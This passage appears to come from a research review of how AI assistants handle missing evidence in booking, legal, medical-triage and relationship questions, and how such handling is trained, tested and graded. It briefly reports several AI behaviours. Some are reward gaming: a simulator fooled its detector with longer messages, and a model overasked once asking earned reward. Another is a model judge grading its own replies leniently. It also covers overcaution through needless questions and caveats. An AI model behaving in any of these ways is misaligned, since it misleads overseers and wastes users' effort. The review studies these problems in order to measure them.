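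Asking more often didn't help either. On the booking tasks, telling models that replies might be incomplete made them ask five times as often after a gap, but changed their success rate by less than two percentage points. The models were poor at recognising what they lacked, and flagged as missing about half of the details they had already received. In a separate test, one request at the right moment recovered far more than asking after every gap.

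Bao and colleagues suspected that ordinary training spreads credit too evenly. If a booking succeeds, a turn that asked for the missing date gets the same credit as one that repeated a failed search. Their method, STAGPO, has the model write a hidden note before each turn about what the task needs, what is missing and how it is filling the gap. STAGPO then finds turns from different attempts whose notes describe the same situation, and gives more credit to the turns that led to better results.

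With 40% of the sentences missing, STAGPO raised success on the booking tasks from 72% to 77% for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 75% to 82% for a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are promising but uncertain. Elsewhere in the study, three training runs with identical settings differed by as much as 6.1 points, more than the smaller model gained. STAGPO also began with a short round of training on 33 of the model's own conversations, which the ordinary method didn't have. But another method with the same head start did much worse, so those conversations alone can't explain the gains.

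Removing evidence at random is a poor imitation of how users select it. Random removal is as likely to delete a remark about groceries as it is to delete a threat, and the simulated user will readily supply either when asked. Someone in a quarrel tends to leave out particular facts, and may leave them out again when asked.

### Missing legal facts and useful caveats

Training in law doesn't automatically teach a model to ask a client for missing information. *LegalOne* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train a model to memorise, understand and reason with the law. Compared with other models Zhang and colleagues tested, this model was weaker at asking about gaps than at detecting them, so developers may have to train the two abilities separately.

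Chen and colleagues list more than twenty rewards for Thomson, including ones for reasoning, drafting and accurate citations, but none specifically for spotting facts that a user left out. After training, the large Thomson model's overall robustness score fell from 66.7 to 60.3, while the small model's rose from 48.7 to 56.3. This score is too broad to show whether either model became better at noticing missing facts.

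One of Thomson's rewards could discourage unnecessary caveats, though. A judge rates each sentence of a research report as material, supporting or non-essential, based on whether the advice would be different without it. The model's reward is the average rating, so boilerplate disclaimers would lower it, while caveats that affect the advice would raise it.

This reward can't detect when a necessary caveat is missing. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses a label that can. For example, if an appeal is possible only within thirty days, the answer "Yes, an appeal is allowed" is labelled incomplete. But the label can't detect unnecessary caveats, so an answer that includes the thirty-day limit and many pointless warnings could still count as complete.

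A developer could combine the two. For the user with three hostile messages, "If your partner punishes you for saying no, I'd be much more worried" would pass both tests, while "I'm an AI and can't replace a professional" would fail the materiality test. Legal researchers can check for a missing condition against an authoritative answer, but there is no such answer for a quarrel, so a developer would need people with relevant expertise, such as domestic violence advocates, to say which conditions a good reply must include.

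### The price of a needless question

The methods differ most in what they do about a question that the user didn't need to answer.

| Method | What discourages needless questions | What happened | Test with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing specific, though the constitution discourages needless caveats | No published figure | Real past conversations, but no live trial |
| AskBench | −0.8 for a question about nothing on the list, −2 for still asking at the end | Asked needlessly on some clear tasks | None |
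| CIGAsk | −0.3 for asking about a clear question | Asked about 26% of clear questions with one model and 3% with another | None |
| Pranav and colleagues | A fixed number of questions in training | Asked too few when free to stop | 76 people |
| STAGPO | Success is worth 5% less for each extra turn | No published figure | None |

CIGAsk penalises unnecessary questions most directly, and this works only because its training data includes clear questions. AskBench penalises poorly targeted questions but does not train the model on users who have already given enough information. STAGPO's discount applies to every extra turn, including useful ones, so it encourages short conversations more than well-judged questions.

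The size of the reward matters as well as its design. In the photograph experiment, one small model requested a better image almost constantly once doing so earned as much reward as a right answer. Developers could avoid retraining by giving the model a checklist, as the researchers did for unemployment claims, but this works only where someone can specify what belongs on it.

They would also have to repeat their tests after every update. Lou and Shin cite a finding by Yang and others that incomplete requests were twice as likely as complete ones to lose accuracy when the model or the prompt changed. An update could therefore weaken a habit of asking good questions without anyone intending it.

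Only Pranav and colleagues tested their trained model in live conversations with people. Their participants could check any detail in the photograph in front of them and were offered a bonus for a good match. A user describing a quarrel has only their memory to check, and may prefer that the assistant doesn't learn everything that happened.

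## What the tests can and cannot measure

How well an assistant seems to handle missing evidence in a test depends partly on who writes the user's message, whether the assistant can ask a question, and who grades the reply. In 2026, two teams gave chatbots the same medical cases and disagreed about how dangerous the results were, partly because their tests differed in these ways.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

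OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing its triage, or judgment of how urgently a patient needs care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They ran each of these 60 cases under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care.

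ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the coming weeks, C for seeing one within a day or two, and D for going straight to the emergency department. The prompt required it to use only the information in the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions.

In emergencies, ChatGPT Health chose C instead of D in 33 of 64 replies (52%). The replies covered only two illnesses, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added four textbook ones, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health chose D all 128 times. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the trouble came in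 cases with an "element of time", where the patient might get worse.

Pooling all six emergencies would cut the error rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often the product misses real emergencies, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. In the published reviews of Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, the same reviewer also pointed out that running a case 16 times isn't much of a test if the variations barely affect the answer.

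In borderline cases, where either of two neighbouring letters was acceptable, remarks from friends and family made the advice less stable, but the study doesn't show that they made it less safe. The remarks raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Those shares give an odds ratio of about 4.5, while the published figure of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that accounts for differences between cases. The abstract says that most changes were towards less urgent care, but this was true of only 21 of the 40 changes, and the 40 include changes that happened without a remark. Only 3 of the 480 borderline replies were less urgent than the acceptable range.

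### What happened when models could answer freely

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the 52% comes from the test itself. In their first experiment, released in March, the researchers gave five models 17 scenarios, both in the forced-choice format and as ordinary patient messages. On an asthma case, three models chose the letter for emergency care 0–24% of the time but recommended emergency care in 100% of their free-text replies.

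Overall, though, the ordinary messages raised accuracy by only 6.4 percentage points. Language models wrote the scenarios under a doctor's direction. The experiment also changed the answer format and other instructions together, so it couldn't isolate the effect of requiring a letter answer.

In October, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a stronger experiment that reversed the overall result. They gave the original 60 cases to six models, keeping the facts the same but changing the wording and the form of the answer.

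| Wording | Answer | Overall accuracy | Emergencies rated below D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original | Free | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's | Free | 78.7% | 50% |

Free-form replies to patient messages now scored lowest. The researchers narrowed their claim, changing "not model capability" in the paper's title to "not only model capability".

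Every reply behind the 50% counted as C, so the figure doesn't mean that the models told half of the emergency patients not to worry. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically said that the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones and see someone that day. If the readings were high or the patient couldn't check, the advice was to go to the emergency department. The model judges had to leave out that condition and score only the main recommendation. A clinician who reviewed a sample of the replies to the two symptom-only emergencies rated the advice appropriate and safe.

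By a rough keyword count, 60% of all free replies made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. Each test ended after one reply, so the patient never answered.

But the format can't explain everything. When given the original prompt and the asthma patient's test results, the six models chose D in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose D in only 3 of 16. The comparison isn't exact, because the six models saw only the plainest version of each case, and ChatGPT Health missed just one of the four emergencies in that version. ChatGPT Health also apparently ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues never tested it, so they can't rule out that it was worse than the models they used.

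They also question whether D was the right answer for asthma, since the patient could still speak in full sentences and their clinician didn't think it was an emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues say the test results pointed to impending respiratory failure. Their three physicians agreed closely on the right answers, but all three were on the team and worked from guidelines that one of them compiled.

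OpenAI objected to the original study on similar grounds. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI also said the product is meant for conversations in which users add context through follow-up questions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that their cases were clear and well organised, so the product would probably do no better with the incomplete messages that people write. That is plausible, but in a real conversation the assistant can also ask for missing information. More information did not always help, however. ChatGPT Health never missed ketoacidosis when it had only the symptoms, but missed it in 5 of 16 replies when it also had test results, often because it treated some of the normal readings as reassuring. The journal's editors asked for data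 on actual use, but the researchers had none.

Newer models may do better. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 4 of 50 high-risk replies. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The cases were different, so these numbers don't measure progress since January.

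### How scoring can reward a guess

A test that checks only the final answer rewards lucky guesses, as ordinary training does. Huang and colleagues' mid-sized model got most of one medical test right even though facts were missing.

Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, tested for guessing by deleting the patient's history from 100 exam questions and adding the option "There is not enough information to answer this question." Four models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, still chose a medical answer 10–20% of the time. On a second exam the rate was 86–92%, but many of those questions were still answerable because the deleted history contained no fact needed to answer them.

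The right response may change when findings are left out. Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same correct answer for the versions with and without findings. For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor, or something more urgent, in 34% of replies with findings and 95% without them. They counted all of these as errors, but seeing a doctor may be sensible when nobody has examined the patient.

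Deferring a decision isn't always right either. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a companion to Fraile Navarro and colleagues' paper, adds a fifth label, "deferred", for conditional answers and has a clinician judge whether deferring was appropriate. For one reply about asthma, the clinician decided that the model should have given an urgent recommendation instead of deferring.

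### Simulated users tell too much

If a test lets the assistant ask questions, something has to answer them, and using a language model is cheaper than hiring people. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), a simulated patient answers from a hospital record that includes medical and family history, so it can report things that a real patient might not know or think to mention. *SIM-UT* (2026) simulates users with local languages, constraints and sometimes adversarial behaviour, and recommends such tests as standard practice for triage chatbots.

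Ordinary AI assistants simulate users poorly. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that assistants playing users write unusually polished, exhaustive messages. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best assistant they tested, only 10.2% of conversations passed as natural, although a conversation had to get past just one of three detectors. Simulators trained on real users' messages sound more natural but may end the conversation before stating what the user needs.

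The researchers trained a simulator called UserLM-2.0 to do both. During training, they rewarded it when a detector classified its messages as coming from a real user. They had to keep retraining the detector because otherwise the simulator learned to get past it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. UserLM-2.0 passed as natural 71.8% of the time. It met all of the researchers' requirements in 46.2% of conversations, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

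This is progress for ordinary tasks, but it doesn't solve the problem of user-selected evidence. Training also rewarded UserLM-2.0 for conveying everything its task called for, but someone who wants a verdict against their partner may write naturally and still never mention a threat they made themselves. A simulator could reproduce such omissions only if researchers knew which facts people leave out, and those data don't yet exist for quarrels. Even in medicine, Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients didn't predict how well real participants would do.

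Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's replies in advance instead. Every model then gets the same reply to the same question, although the writer still decides how forthcoming the patient is.

### When model judges and clinicians disagree

A program can check a multiple-choice answer, but someone has to read a free-text reply to grade it. In July 2026, Afrasyab tested whether language models can do this grading reliably. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and collected replies from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, express suitable uncertainty or ask a question.

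The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians graded a sample of 50 without knowing which model had written each reply or how the models had judged it.

| Grader | Replies rated appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Clinician G | 70% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Clinician O | 52% |

All four judges were more lenient than Clinician O, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than Clinician G. Even when all four judges approved a reply, Clinician O rejected it 26% of the time and Clinician G 16%.

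The choice of judge also changed the ranking. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own replies overconfident, which put it second of the four models. The other three judges rated 30% of them overconfident, which put it third. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 gave every model a lower overconfidence rate than the other judges did. After an adjustment for that, its rate for its own replies was still about 10 points lower than theirs, though with so few replies this could be chance.

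The clinicians agreed with each other on only 74% of the replies, so their judgments are an imperfect standard. Of the 33 different messages in their sample, 14 were still answerable despite the deletions, according to Afrasyab's own check. Twenty-four, including some of those 14, stopped in the middle of a word, which gives a model a clue that something is missing that it wouldn't get from a user who forgets to mention a symptom.

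### A test that separates these problems

A better test could start with 150 cases: 50 about symptoms, 50 about legal or benefits claims, and 50 about quarrels. For each case, researchers would write a complete version, a version missing a material fact, and a version missing a detail that doesn't matter. In the eviction case, the second version might omit the date on the notice and the third the landlord's name. All three should read like finished messages.

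Two experts from outside the team would write the right answer for each possible value of the missing fact. If the answers are the same for every value, the researchers should remove a different fact. For a quarrel with a partner, the complete version would contain the whole correspondence, and the incomplete version only the three worst messages. The right response to the incomplete version might be to give safety advice without judging the partner.

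The assistant would reply freely and could ask up to three questions. A person would match each question to a scripted answer. Some answers would be full, some vague and some "I don't know." The researchers should run every case several times, both in the consumer apps and through developer interfaces, since Klem and Peters found that the two can behave differently.

They would then report separate scores.

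| Version | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Material fact missing | The assistant asks for the fact or says how it would change the answer |
| Unimportant detail missing | The assistant answers correctly without asking for the detail |
| Complete | The assistant answers correctly without needless questions or caveats |

A single average would not distinguish an assistant that is always cautious from one that can tell when evidence is missing. The last column in this invented example therefore counts a case only if the assistant handles both the incomplete and complete versions well.

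| Assistant | Names the gap | Answers the complete case | Average | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Always asks | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Usually tells them apart | 80% | 85% | 82.5% | 68% |

(The 68% assumes that success on one version is independent of success on the other.)

The test should also report how often the assistant's final answer is right after the scripted replies, and whether any advice it gave before then was safe to follow. Otherwise an assistant could score well by asking a good question and ignoring the answer, or by asking it when the patient should be calling an ambulance.

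Graders should get specific questions. "Does the assistant ask for the date on the notice, or say how the date matters?" leaves less room for disagreement than "Is the assistant suitably uncertain?" Two experts could grade 200 replies without seeing the models' names. A model judge from a different company could grade the rest, provided its grades match the experts' about as often as the experts' grades match each other.

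The researchers should also test the assistants with real people who bring their own symptoms, claims and quarrels. They could randomly assign each person to an ordinary assistant or one designed to handle missing evidence better. They would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of conversations where the assistant finds the missing fact.

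After each conversation, an interviewer would go through a list of relevant facts and ask which ones the person had left out, and why. Where possible, the researchers would check the answers against records. This would help measure how often people leave facts out of their accounts of quarrels by accident, from embarrassment or to get a more favorable verdict.

When a user describes a quarrel, researchers would also need the other person's account. They should seek it only if both people agree and neither is afraid of the other, which researchers would have to check with each person in private. That rule would exclude many of the people most at risk, so domestic violence advocates should write and grade scripted cases to test the assistant's safety advice.
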